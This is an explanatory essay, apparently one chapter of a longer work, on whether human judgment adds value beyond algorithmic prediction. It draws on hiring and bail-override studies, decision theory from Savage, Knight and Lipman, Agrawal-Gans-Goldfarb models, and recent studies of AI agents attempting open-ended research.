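*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred. The median worker left after 99 days, much of it spent in paid training, so the researchers judged a hire mainly by how long the person stayed. The ratings seem to have helped, since people hired after a workplace adopted the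 test stayed about 25 percent longer.

The researchers had data on 445 managers who made 91,000 hires from 400,000 applicants. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired one applicant while a higher-rated one was not hired. They compared managers at the same location and adjusted for the number and ratings of the applicants. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, the people that manager hired stayed in the job for 6 to 7 percent less time. The researchers also had data on output per hour for about a quarter of all hires, and they found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for higher output.

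The researchers couldn't see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned her down would appear to have overruled the test. The result held when they looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The managers may still have known useful things, but the result means that any benefit from their knowledge was smaller than the harm from favouritism and mistakes. They were also choosing people for solitary, repetitive work, which left little for them to know, and they generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn it. Hoffman and colleagues mention other research in which human discretion helped with more skilled work, such as reviewing scientific proposals. A director choosing a deputy from people she has worked with for ten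 years is in a very different position.

### The outcomes nobody sees

Managers never find out how long the people they rejected would have stayed. Hoffman and colleagues could partly estimate this because firms sometimes hired a rejected applicant a month or more later. Green applicants whom a manager had passed over for a red one stayed roughly 14 percent longer than the red one did, and yellow applicants passed over for a red one stayed roughly 12 percent longer. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed about 4 percent longer, though that estimate is imprecise. These comparisons cover only people whom the firm eventually hired.

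The problem is worse in bail cases, because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and that an algorithm would also have released 80, including 70 of the same people. Of those 70, 14 miss court or commit a crime. So do 3 of the 10 whom only the judge would release, which brings her total to 17. The algorithm's total could be anything from 14 to 24, because the judge detained the 10 defendants whom only the algorithm would have released.

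A researcher might fill the gap by finding released defendants with similar records. If 20 percent of them misbehaved, he would assign 2 cases of misconduct to the missing 10, giving the algorithm a total of 16, slightly better than the judge's. But this assumes that the judge knew nothing useful beyond the record, when the researcher is trying to find out whether she did. If she detained those 10 because of a relevant fact that the algorithm didn't have, they were more dangerous than their records suggest.

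Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, solved the problem using data from a large mid-Atlantic US city that assigned bail cases to judges more or less at random. Each judge therefore got a similar mix of defendants, but some judges released more of them. Suppose that, among defendants the algorithm would release, judges who free 80 percent see misconduct in 19.5 percent of those they free, and judges who free 90 percent see it in 21 percent. Extending that trend to a judge who frees all of them gives 22.5 percent. In the example above, the algorithm's total would then be 22.5 percent of 80, or 18, slightly worse than the judge's 17.

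The study compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, because a judge who wanted to detain fewer people would otherwise look bad at predicting. Without random assignment, the same data would have been compatible with anywhere from 0 to 98 percent of the judges doing worse than the algorithm.

The study covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode the algorithm in 18 percent of cases, detaining 12 percent of the defendants it recommended releasing and releasing 54 percent of those it recommended detaining. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. An estimated 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges who did worse chose their overrides no better than chance.

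A few judges seemed to have useful knowledge. They had about as many years of experience as the others, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A court couldn't simply put them in charge, because most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the few who have it.

Most of what the good judges knew was in writing. Judges in this city generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The report gave the algorithm's recommendation along with facts that the algorithm did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges, whether the defendant was homeless, and any warning from a pretrial officer that the defendant might harm someone. Angelova and colleagues call these facts private information, though only the algorithm lacked them. A better algorithm could include many of them, so the good judges'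 advantage is weak evidence for knowledge that cannot be recorded.

The other judges had the same reports but used them badly. They gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to the officers' warnings. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk people. In a survey, they said they put much more weight on demographic factors such as race than the better judges did, and less on mental health, drug use and financial resources.

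### What later studies of overrides found

Some newer research is less favourable to algorithms. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases, in which only some judges saw an algorithm's recommendations. Those judges followed the recommendations about 70 percent of the time, but seeing them made no significant difference to the rate of mistakes. In a 2025 analysis of this trial, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the algorithm alone would have made more mistakes than the judges, and that it recommended cash bail too readily. The trial used a different algorithm in a different place from the earlier study, so both findings could be correct for their own courts.

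Ashesh Rambachan estimated in 2024 that at least 20 percent of judges in another set of bail cases made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide only the kinds of cases where judges made these mistakes gave better results than letting judges decide every case. Whether the algorithm should decide every case depended on assumptions about the policy's goals.

A person can override a tool's advice while agreeing with its prediction. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a tool that Virginia judges used in sentencing. Age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges would depart from its advice, and Black defendants tended to get longer sentences as a result. However, judges also have to consider what punishment an offender deserves. A judge who spares a young man from prison may agree that he is likely to offend again but think he is too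 young for prison. Bail decisions are a better test of private information because, in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct.

Judges also have to consider their own position. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to their usual rate soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Releasing the wrong person had become more dangerous for the judges, who presumably hadn't learned more about defendants in that period.

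*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes research by the economist Alex Albright on Kentucky, where adding a recommendation changed judges' decisions even when the underlying prediction stayed the same. Albright found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. A judge who follows a recommendation can point to it if the defendant later commits a crime, so Albright suggests that the algorithm changed decisions partly by making mistakes less damaging to the judge.

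### When people know how others predict them

Incentives also affect the people a model makes predictions about, who, unlike a storm, can change their behaviour in response to a prediction. For example, a loan applicant who learns that the bank favours people with savings may borrow money for a week to appear to have some. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it to control people.

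In the vaccination campaign, suppose that 100 of a country's 200 clinics have a working refrigerator. All 100 report it, and so do 10 of the others by mistake, so 100 of the 110 reports are correct, or about 91 percent. The ministry then announces that it will send vaccines and extra money only to clinics that report a working refrigerator. Soon 60 of the 100 clinics without one are reporting one too. Now only 100 of the 160 reports are correct, or about 63 percent, but a model trained on the old reports still gives each one a 91 percent chance of being correct. Collecting more of the old reports wouldn't help, because they describe how clinics behaved before they had a reason to lie.

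An experienced official might have expected this, because she has seen clinic managers respond to money before and knows which of them are short of it. This is probably the strongest argument for human judgment about incentives. But a model given information about the new payments can also infer who gains from giving a certain answer, since books and newspapers contain many examples of people cheating for money. The risk is greatest with a formula that uses only the reports, because it cannot account for the change in rules.

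People can also game human decision-makers. Job applicants learn what interviewers like to hear, and an official who has relied on clinics' reports for twenty years may keep trusting them out of habit. But a widely used model is easier to game in one respect, because someone with access to it can try thousands of slightly different applications and see which succeed, whereas a human official would soon get suspicious or lose patience. People also have more reason to study a model that a hundred banks use than the preferences of one loan officer.

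The ministry could limit the damage without relying on anyone's intuition. It could inspect a random sample of clinics and retrain the model on what the inspectors find. It could also use data that is hard to fake, such as a temperature log that the refrigerator transmits automatically. Clinics may find ways around these measures too, so somebody has to keep checking.

### What an AI system could learn at work

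Companies can now give AI systems access to employees' email, files and meeting transcripts. This should close much of the knowledge gap left by facts people never thought to mention. An organisation chart may show that the finance director approves every contract, while the messages show that nobody sends her one until her deputy has agreed to it, which a newcomer might take a year to work out.

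People reveal more about their office in messages than they intend. After the energy company Enron collapsed, an American regulator published a large collection of its employees' emails. In *Phrases That Signal Workplace Hierarchy* (2012), the computer scientist Eric Gilbert used them to show that certain words and phrases help predict whether someone is writing to a superior. He didn't need anyone at Enron to explain how people there deferred to their bosses. Modern language models can read whole conversations, so they should be able to learn considerably more from similar material.

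However, an AI system's access usually stops at the edge of its organisation. In a takeover, the buyer's system can read the buyer's email but not the seller's, which may contain the most useful information. The buyer's human advisers can't read the seller's email either, but one of them may have heard at dinner that the seller's chairman is ill. The system would have this information only if the adviser passed it on.

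People also choose what to write down. An employee who knows that an AI system reads her messages may tell a colleague in person that a manager is inflating the sales figures. She would probably have avoided email anyway, but the system gives her another reason to. As an organisation relies more on messages to find misconduct, people will discuss it less in them. The remaining messages would then make the office look more honest than it is, just as the clinics' reports made the refrigerators look more reliable than they were.

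People share some facts only with a listener they trust. The employee might tell a colleague who has kept her secrets before and has told her a few in return. But people don't always prefer to confide in a human. Gale Lucas and colleagues reported in 2014 that people were less afraid to disclose things about themselves to a virtual interviewer when they believed a computer, rather than a person, was running it. Those people were worried about embarrassment, whereas someone reporting her manager is worried about losing her job, so who can read the transcript matters more to her. A company could promise that managers will never see what employees tell the system, but employees who remember what happened to the last person who complained may not believe it.

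## Deciding what the decision is about

The walker with the umbrella could compare expected values because somebody had already listed two options and two kinds of weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* likewise presents expected utility as a ranking of gambles over a set of consequences that the theory takes for granted. The theory doesn't include a step for finding other options, such as taking a taxi.

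A missing option can matter more than a bad forecast. In the invented version of the takeover, a buyer who could make only one offer gained 10 million by bidding 90 despite the feud. Suppose an adviser now suggests sending the buyer's chairman, who gets on well with the seller, to offer 80 in person, and this raises the chance of acceptance from 0.3 to 0.7. The expected gain from offering 80 is then 14 million. The buyer could have forecast the seller's response to the original two offers perfectly and still missed this better plan.

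In most organisations, several people write the list of options and considerations without thinking of it as a list. A chief executive who asks how much to offer for a company has already left out the option of building the same product in-house. The advisers then choose a range of prices, perhaps using a spreadsheet from the last deal that has rows for debt and tax but none for personal relations. If they give the problem to an AI model, it starts from their version, though it can suggest additions.

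### Small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage, who worked out the standard theory of expected utility with personal probabilities, discussed this problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) by contrasting two proverbs. Taken literally, "look before you leap" would require a person to choose one plan for their whole life, covering everything that might happen. Savage thought this was absurd, since nobody could plan even a picnic that way. People instead follow "cross that bridge when you come to it" and confine their attention to a "small world" with few enough possibilities to think through.

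His example is a man called Jones who can buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep his thousand dollars. Jones could treat these as three certain outcomes in a small world, but each is a gamble in a larger one. The convertible will suit him better if he gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and he will regret buying either car if someone in his family falls ill and he needs the money. He will choose well in the small world only if the values he puts on the cars already account for those gambles.

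Savage said he couldn't formulate criteria for selecting a small world. He suspected that the selection was a matter of judgment and experience, and that no complete and precise principles could guide it. So he left the first step of his theory to judgment, but he didn't argue that this judgment was anything more than experience.

Jones can partly check his small world by adding a detail to it. If he includes a 5 percent chance of illness and still prefers the convertible, he was right to leave illness out. But he can check only the details that occur to him.

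### Knight on business judgment

The economist Frank Knight gave judgment a larger role in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for chances that people can measure. A champagne maker doesn't know which bottles will burst, but knows roughly what proportion will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. He used "uncertainty" for cases like a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer has no set of similar cases from which to calculate the odds, so has to form an estimate and then estimate how far to trust it. Knight thought profit came from uncertainty, because firms can insure against measurable risks but somebody has to bear the rest.

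Since Knight wrote, forecasters have shown that people can put useful probabilities on events that happen only once. Each question in a forecasting tournament may be unique, but a forecaster who answers hundreds of them builds a record. Knight said that business judgment is chiefly judgment of people, because the head of a large firm mostly chooses whose estimates to rely on. A board that has no statistics on similar factories can still keep a record of how its managers' estimates turned out.

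A board has more trouble with outcomes that nobody has thought of, since it can't ask anyone to forecast them. It can add a row called "something else" and estimate its probability with a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised while breaking codes in the Second World War. The chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If a company's records of past acquisitions list 60 serious problems, and 12 of them are the only one of their kind, the chance that the next serious problem will be of a new kind is about 12/60, or 20 percent.

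This works only if future deals resemble past ones. It also leaves the payoffs unspecified, because nobody can say what an unknown problem will cost. The board could respond by preferring deals it can get out of, or by keeping some cash in reserve, but the formula doesn't determine how much.

### Deciding how long to think

Looking for more options takes time, so the board also has to decide when to stop. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) begins with a puzzle that Savage posed in 1967. Someone is offered a bet on a remote digit of π. Expected utility theory requires people to act on everything that follows from what they know, so the bettor would have to work out the digit, even if doing so cost more than the prize.

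Lipman gives a similar example in which a person can take $100 or a mystery prize. The prize is nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The person can see the number and knows the rule, but doesn't know whether the number is prime. If they think it's equally likely to be prime or not, each option is worth $100 on average. If they find out before choosing, they will get $100 when the number is prime and $200 when it isn't, for an average of $150. So finding out is worth up to $50.

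People facing a problem may not know how hard it is to solve, or whether their calculator can solve it. They could buy a book of algorithms, but would first have to decide whether the book was worth the money. Every decision about how to decide seems to require an earlier one. Economists modeling people with limited reasoning ability had a related problem, because they often assumed that such people choose actions imperfectly but choose the best possible method of deciding, which seems inconsistent.

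Lipman's solution is to build a list of everything the person could do:

1. The list starts with the available actions, and the person is uncertain how good each one is.
2. Lipman adds every way of investigating that uncertainty, such as using the calculator.
3. The person is uncertain about these methods too, so he adds every way of investigating them, and so on.
4. He then asks whether the list is ever complete, so that adding the ways of investigating everything on it adds nothing new. Mathematicians call this a fixed point.

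Lipman proves that the list is eventually complete, as long as there is some limit on how much a single calculation can reveal. Infinitely many rounds of additions may not be enough, because a person could plan to use a method from the first round, then one from the second, and so on forever, and no single round would contain that plan. He therefore uses a standard technique from set theory to keep adding to the list after infinitely many rounds. The economist does this when building the model, so the person never has to think through an endless series.

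The proof removes the apparent inconsistency. An economist can describe someone with limited reasoning as choosing whatever seems best to them from the complete list, which includes thinking for longer. But what seems best may be a terrible choice. The proof doesn't show how to draw up the list in a real problem, and Lipman points out that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself.

For the question of judgment, it matters more that he starts from the person's "gut-level" view of the options without explaining where it comes from. He says forming this first view is an important and difficult problem, and that even the order of the options could affect it. Suppose a player has a list of 45,000 strategies, and the second is better than the first whatever happens. The player will probably notice this and avoid the first. If the better strategy is 20,000th on the list instead, the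 player is more likely to miss the comparison and use the worse one.

So deliberation has to start from something that isn't the result of deliberation, just as people must at some point apply a rule without consulting another, by Kant's regress argument. This starting point could be as ordinary as the rule programmers give a chess program for dividing its time between moves. The program doesn't have to deliberate about the rule before moving, and programmers can improve the rule by having the program play thousands of games. In an unusual position the program may stop searching too soon, as people also do.

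### Spotting an opportunity

Someone also has to notice that there is a decision to make. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) call this opportunity judgment, which they define as the ability to recognise opportunities to start or improve a process. They distinguish it from payoff judgment, which in this paper means knowing which action to take in a given state.

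In their simplest model, a designer is improving a product. Each time she looks at it, she has a probability γ of spotting a possible improvement. If she spots one, she makes it and gains *M*, the value of the improvement minus the cost of her effort. Then she looks again. The first time she finds nothing, she stops. Let *V* be the expected value of the whole process before she first looks. With probability γ she gains *M* and is back where she started, with *V* still ahead of her. So:

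*V* = γ(*M* + *V*)

*V* − γ*V* = γ*M*

*V* = γ*M*/(1 − γ)

The average number of improvements she makes is γ/(1 − γ), which rises steeply as γ approaches 1:

| γ | Average number of improvements | *V* if *M* = 1 | *V* if *M* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 9 | 18 |

Raising γ from 0.8 to 0.9 halves the chance that she will stop after any given look, and it more than doubles *V*.

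Better tools make opportunity judgment more valuable because they raise *M*. Design software lets her make each improvement with less effort and better results. If it doubles *M* from 1 to 2, the benefit of raising γ from 0.8 to 0.9 increases from 5 to 10. The output gap between a designer at 0.8 and one at 0.9 also doubles, though the better designer still produces 2.25 times as much.

The simple model probably exaggerates these gains, because it assumes that the tenth improvement is as easy to spot as the first. In Agrawal and colleagues' general model, opportunities can become harder to find. If γ starts at 0.9 and falls by 0.1 after each improvement, *V* is about 2.7*M* instead of 9*M*.

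None of this requires the designer to be human. Agrawal and colleagues say that generative AI provides aspects of both kinds of judgment, and they acknowledge in a footnote that a tool could improve opportunity judgment directly. Yet they conclude that better tools may make full automation less attractive by making human judgment more valuable. This conclusion depends on their assumption that an automated system's judgment is fixed in advance and no better than a person's. If a person has a γ of 0.9 and the machine has 0.81, the machine's *V* is about 4.3*M*, less than half of the person's 9*M*. But a machine with a γ of 0.95 would have a *V* of 19*M*. The formula shows that being good at spotting opportunities is valuable, but only evidence can show whether people or machines are better at it.

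### Is framing a separate capacity?

Choosing the options, the states and the question itself is often called framing. A defender of judgment can point out that inference alone can't do it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, moves probability between possibilities that are already on the list. It multiplies each one's current probability by a number that depends on the new evidence, so a possibility with zero probability stays at zero. The typhoid physician never considered that his own hands might be spreading the disease. As long as he gave that explanation no probability, he wouldn't have learned the truth from a thousand more patients, because something other than Bayes' rule had to add it to the list.

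The opposing view is that past cases can supply these possibilities. Other doctors already knew that hands could carry infection, and one of them might have suggested it at once. Similarly, an adviser who knows of past takeovers ruined by a feud could ask about feuds in every new deal.

The adviser can also calculate whether to ask. Suppose one pair of chief executives in five is on bad terms, the buyer can make only one offer, and the other numbers are the same as before. Without asking, the adviser should estimate the chance that the seller accepts 80 as 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, so bidding 80 is worth 12.4 million. If the adviser asks, the buyer can bid 80 if there is no feud and 90 if there is one, which is worth 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 10 = 13.2 million. So asking is worth 800,000, far more than the cost of a phone call. On this account, noticing which facts matter means knowing which questions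 have mattered before and estimating what the answers are worth.

The defender is right that producing possibilities is a different job from revising their probabilities, but experience may still do both. Past cases suggest possibilities, and inference helps to decide which are worth investigating. Past cases don't directly suggest every possibility. People seem to find many of the others by combining old ideas or borrowing one from another field. A language model can also produce combinations, probably more than anyone could check. It is harder to tell which ones deserve attention and when to give up on them.

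### Choosing what to research

Scientific research tests these abilities because researchers have to choose a question and often have to change it. They call skill at this "research taste", which *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines as judgment about what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try.

AI companies haven't handed this job to their own systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company now has an automated research intern, which can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But a person has done much of the framing by the time a task is well defined, and OpenAI says that "people still set our research priorities". High-level planning accounts for a minimal fraction of the text that its agents produce. That fraction is weak evidence by itself, because a decision to drop a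 project takes one sentence and the project's code may take thousands of lines. *rTaste* (2026) cites a risk assessment by the AI evaluation organisation METR, which found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

People may keep these decisions because they are better at them, or because they want to stay in control. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about skill in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data meets data unlike what it has seen before. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model use,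 plus extra computing power, to answer each question and write a paper. The original researchers then graded the results from 1 to 6.

The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the researchers gave the papers a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections. The agents were fairly good at suggesting promising answers to the research questions. The researchers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and interesting, and similar to their own early ideas. People had chosen the questions, so the experiment didn't test whether agents can find a good one.

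The agents did badly at deciding what to do next. The agent working on personas planned about 40 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. David Africa, one of the graders, said an agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

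Kirgis and colleagues mostly blame a lack of judgment and creativity, but some of the coauthors think the agents reasoned badly or got locked into their early conclusions. Simple arithmetic shows why bad reasoning could be the cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hypothesis has an even chance of being true. A small experiment would detect the effect 30 percent of the time if the hypothesis is true, and would wrongly report one 5 percent of the time if it is false. After a negative result, the probability that the hypothesis is true is:

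0.5 × 0.7/(0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.42

An agent that drops the idea at this point has treated weak evidence as decisive. An experienced researcher might keep going because she has seen good ideas fail their first small test, or because she can do this calculation. Neither explanation requires judgment to be a separate faculty. But the agents also failed to think of new approaches after their first ones failed, and better statistics wouldn't necessarily have helped with that.

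The agents were also bad at deciding how long to think. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, leaving almost nothing for writing the paper, with nearly 100 hours remaining. An agent could plausibly learn to manage a budget from records of past projects, much as programmers tune how a chess program uses its time.

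This is a small study. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. The agents had to submit a paper even if they found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They plan to test more papers and newer models.

Other researchers have turned parts of research taste into forecasting problems. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training small language models to predict which of two ideas will do better on a benchmark before anyone tries either. In *TasteVal* (2026), models use the results of earlier experiments to predict the score of another one. Such predictions are useful because a researcher who can already predict a result can skip that experiment and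 use the computing time for ones whose results are uncertain. If most of taste is prediction of this kind, people and machines can both learn it from records of past results. But these tests supply the ideas and experiments, so they don't measure the ability to come up with them.

Zhong and colleagues included that work when they compared more than 90,000 research proposals from six language models, across four fields, with what human researchers had cited and proposed. The models reached about 26 percent of the human level at matching the literature and 18 percent at matching the ideas. They took up many of the same tasks and methods as people but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches.

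A low match with the field isn't necessarily a failure, because a model with better ideas would also match poorly. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked experts to compare AI proposals with real papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. The AI proposals fell furthest behind the papers on expected success, and those whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst. This suggests that the unusual ideas were mostly weak, rather than good ideas that people had overlooked. However, the experts were predicting success, and they could share the field's blind spots.

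Running the experiments would be a better check, since opinions of an idea can change once somebody tries it. In *rTaste*, an agent reads a new paper, proposes five cheap experiments, forecasts whether each will reach a threshold set in advance, and ranks them before any are run. This can distinguish an agent with poor ideas from one that has good ideas but chooses the wrong one to pursue.

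## Working out what outcomes are worth

A board that has listed its options and forecast their results still has to work out how good each result would be. Economists usually assume that decision-makers already know this. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) drop that assumption in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*. In their model, a decision needs prediction, which identifies the state of the world, and payoff judgment, which means working out what each action is worth in each state.

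Their example is a bank deciding whether to approve a credit card payment that might be fraudulent. The bank has to compare the harm of paying a thief with the harm of turning away an honest customer. Suppose a fraudulent payment costs it $200 and refusing an honest customer costs it $10. The bank should refuse the payment when the chance of fraud, *p*, satisfies 200*p* > 10(1 − *p*), or is above about 4.8 percent. If refusing an honest customer costs $50 instead, the threshold rises to 20 percent. The bank should then approve a payment with a 10 percent chance of fraud, which it would have refused at the lower threshold, even though the forecast is the same.

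### The model for one decision

Suppose a musician has a steady teaching job, worth 5 to her, and an offer to tour with a band. The band is equally likely to become famous or stay obscure, and she doesn't know whether she would like either life. Either life is worth 10 to her if she likes it and −4 if she doesn't, with equal chances. Whether she would like fame has no bearing on whether she would like obscurity.

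- With neither prediction nor judgment, she values touring at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3, so she keeps her job and gets 5.
- With prediction alone, she might learn that the band will certainly be famous. But she still doesn't know whether she would like fame, so touring is still worth 3 and she still gets 5.
- With judgment alone, she knows how she would like each life but not which one she would get. There is a quarter chance that she would like both, in which case she tours and gets 10. If she would like only one, touring is a gamble worth 3, so she keeps her job, as she does if she would like neither. Her average is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 5 = 6.25.
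- With both, she knows which life she would get and whether she would like it. Half the time she tours and gets 10, and otherwise she gets 5, for an average of 7.5.

Judgment raises the value that prediction adds from 0 to 1.25, and prediction raises the value that judgment adds from 1.25 to 2.5. A forecast is useful only if it could change what she does, and it can't if she has no idea which life she would prefer. Economists call prediction and judgment complements because each makes the other more valuable. This is the economic argument for expecting cheap AI forecasts to make human judgment more valuable.

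The argument works only up to a point. In the full model, judgment takes time, and the delay reduces the payoff. Suppose that thinking through one kind of life leaves her with 90 percent of her eventual payoff. With a forecast, she has to think about only one life, so she can expect 0.9 × 7.5 = 6.75. Without a forecast, she thinks about fame first and considers obscurity only if she would like fame. Her expected payoff is then 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 7.5, or about 5.29.

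| Share of the payoff left after thinking about one life | Best result without a forecast | Best result with a forecast | What the forecast adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 80% | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 90% | 5.29 | 6.75 | 1.46 |
| 100% | 6.25 | 7.5 | 1.25 |

As a person gets quicker at judging what outcomes are worth, a forecast at first becomes more valuable to her. It then becomes slightly less valuable, because she loses little by evaluating outcomes that never happen. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that forecasts and judgment are generally complements as long as judgment isn't too difficult. They also show formally that the two become substitutes once judgment is easy.

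Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) argue in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that better forecasts also change which kind of judgment is useful. Suppose the musician now knows that touring is worth 10 if the band becomes famous and −4 if it doesn't. Without a forecast, she stays at home. If she discovers a hidden benefit of fame, such as the chance to write film music, the 10 might become 16. Touring would then be worth 6 on average, so she would go. If she discovers a hidden cost, such as missing her children, the 10 might become 4, and she would still stay at home.

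If she knows the band will be famous, she will go whether or not she finds out about the film music, but she would stay at home if she found out how much she would miss her children. So in this model, better forecasts make it more useful to spot what is wrong with an attractive plan.

### Why the judge in the model is human

This arithmetic doesn't require a person to supply the judgment. If a second machine worked out how much the musician would like each life, she would still get 7.5. In a footnote to the 2019 chapter, Agrawal and colleagues write, "we assume that only humans can do judgment". Their reason is that AI had no way to work out what humans value, apart from some rudimentary experiments.

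A machine can learn some payoffs from people's choices. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly showing a person two short clips of its movements and asking which was better. The person made about 900 choices, and nobody wrote a formula for a good backflip. A program learned to predict which clip the person would prefer, and the robot practised the movements that the program scored highly. AI companies have since used similar methods to train chatbots. Learning whether someone would enjoy fame is much harder than learning what makes a good backflip, but in both cases the machine has to learn a payoff.

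In the 2018 paper, Agrawal and colleagues define judgment as an intervention that nobody can describe, because a machine could include anything people could describe in its predictions. This makes it partly true by definition that judgment is a human role. But machines can learn some things that people can't describe, such as how to recognise a face.

In the 2019 chapter, machines can take over judgments that people have already made. Engineers can program a self-driving car, for example, because they know which action is best in each situation. Agrawal and colleagues speculate that machines will handle common situations, where people have worked out the right action, and the rarest ones, where nobody knows anything better than a safe default. People would handle the situations in between. A bank's computer might approve a payment for weekly groceries and refuse one unlike any in its records,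 while an employee reviews a large but plausible purchase. On this view, the most complex tasks could be among the easier ones to automate.

### Learning payoffs by living through them

The 2019 chapter treats judgment as thought, and assumes that after each decision the decision-maker loses whatever they worked out. A companion paper, *Human Judgment and AI Pricing* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018), ties judgment to experience instead. In its model, people can learn what an action is worth in a state only by living through that state. The musician would have to become famous to find out what fame is worth to her.

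In one version, people learn by experimenting. With the musician's numbers, trying the risky action in an unfamiliar state means giving up a sure 5 for something worth 3 on average, an average loss of 2. What she learns is worth 2.5 on average each time that state comes up again. A bank that handles millions of payments should clearly run such experiments, but a musician may get only one chance at a career, and by the time she knows that she dislikes fame, somebody else may have her teaching job.

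She could also learn from other people's experience. Suppose a machine trained on records of thousands of performers predicts with 90 percent accuracy whether someone like her would enjoy a given life. If it predicts that she would, touring is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−4) = 8.6. If it predicts that she wouldn't, she keeps her job and gets 5. With a perfect forecast of the band's future as well, she would average 6.8, compared with 7.5 if she knew for certain whether she would enjoy the life. The machine would be useful to her if it were right more than about 64 percent of the time.

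People may not be very good at predicting what they will enjoy. In a 2009 experiment by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, women predicted how much they would enjoy a speed date. Their predictions were more accurate when they knew how much another woman had enjoyed meeting the same man than when they had his profile and photograph, though most of them thought the profile would be more useful. So a person doesn't always have to live through something to know what it is worth to them, and a stranger's report can be a better guide than their own imagination.

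### When prediction replaces judgment

*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* ends with a concession that weakens the case for a lasting human role. Agrawal and colleagues point out that when a person overrules a machine because of a hidden cost, the intervention becomes data. With enough of these interventions, the machine may learn when such costs arise and stop recommending the risky action in those cases, so that prediction replaces judgment. A company could speed this up by having the machine make more recommendations for people to respond to.

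Agrawal and colleagues note that employees may sabotage the training if they expect the machine to take their jobs. This could slow a company down, but the company may already have years of records from before anyone had a reason to mislead it. They also note that some events, such as presidential elections, are too rare to learn from. People have this problem too, as the executive with ten acquisitions did, although people may have other knowledge to draw on.

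The last limit is privacy, since people may refuse to give a machine information they would give a person. A person may then have to decide because they have the facts, even if they weigh them no better than the machine would. All of these limits concern the supply of data, and none makes judgment different in kind from prediction.

Agrawal and colleagues also assume in their model that human judgment is accurate, though they acknowledge that real people are biased. A machine trained on the decisions of the hiring managers who overrode their test would have learned to choose people who left sooner. It would do better to learn from how long people stayed.

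Prat (2019), in a comment on *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, doubts that AI can solve the problem of payoffs. A university can train an algorithm to predict applicants' grades, but its real goals include its reputation, its finances and producing ethical graduates. Nobody knows how admitting people with high grades affects these goals. Prat says AI can't answer such questions, and suggests using theory to study the past or using qualitative methods.

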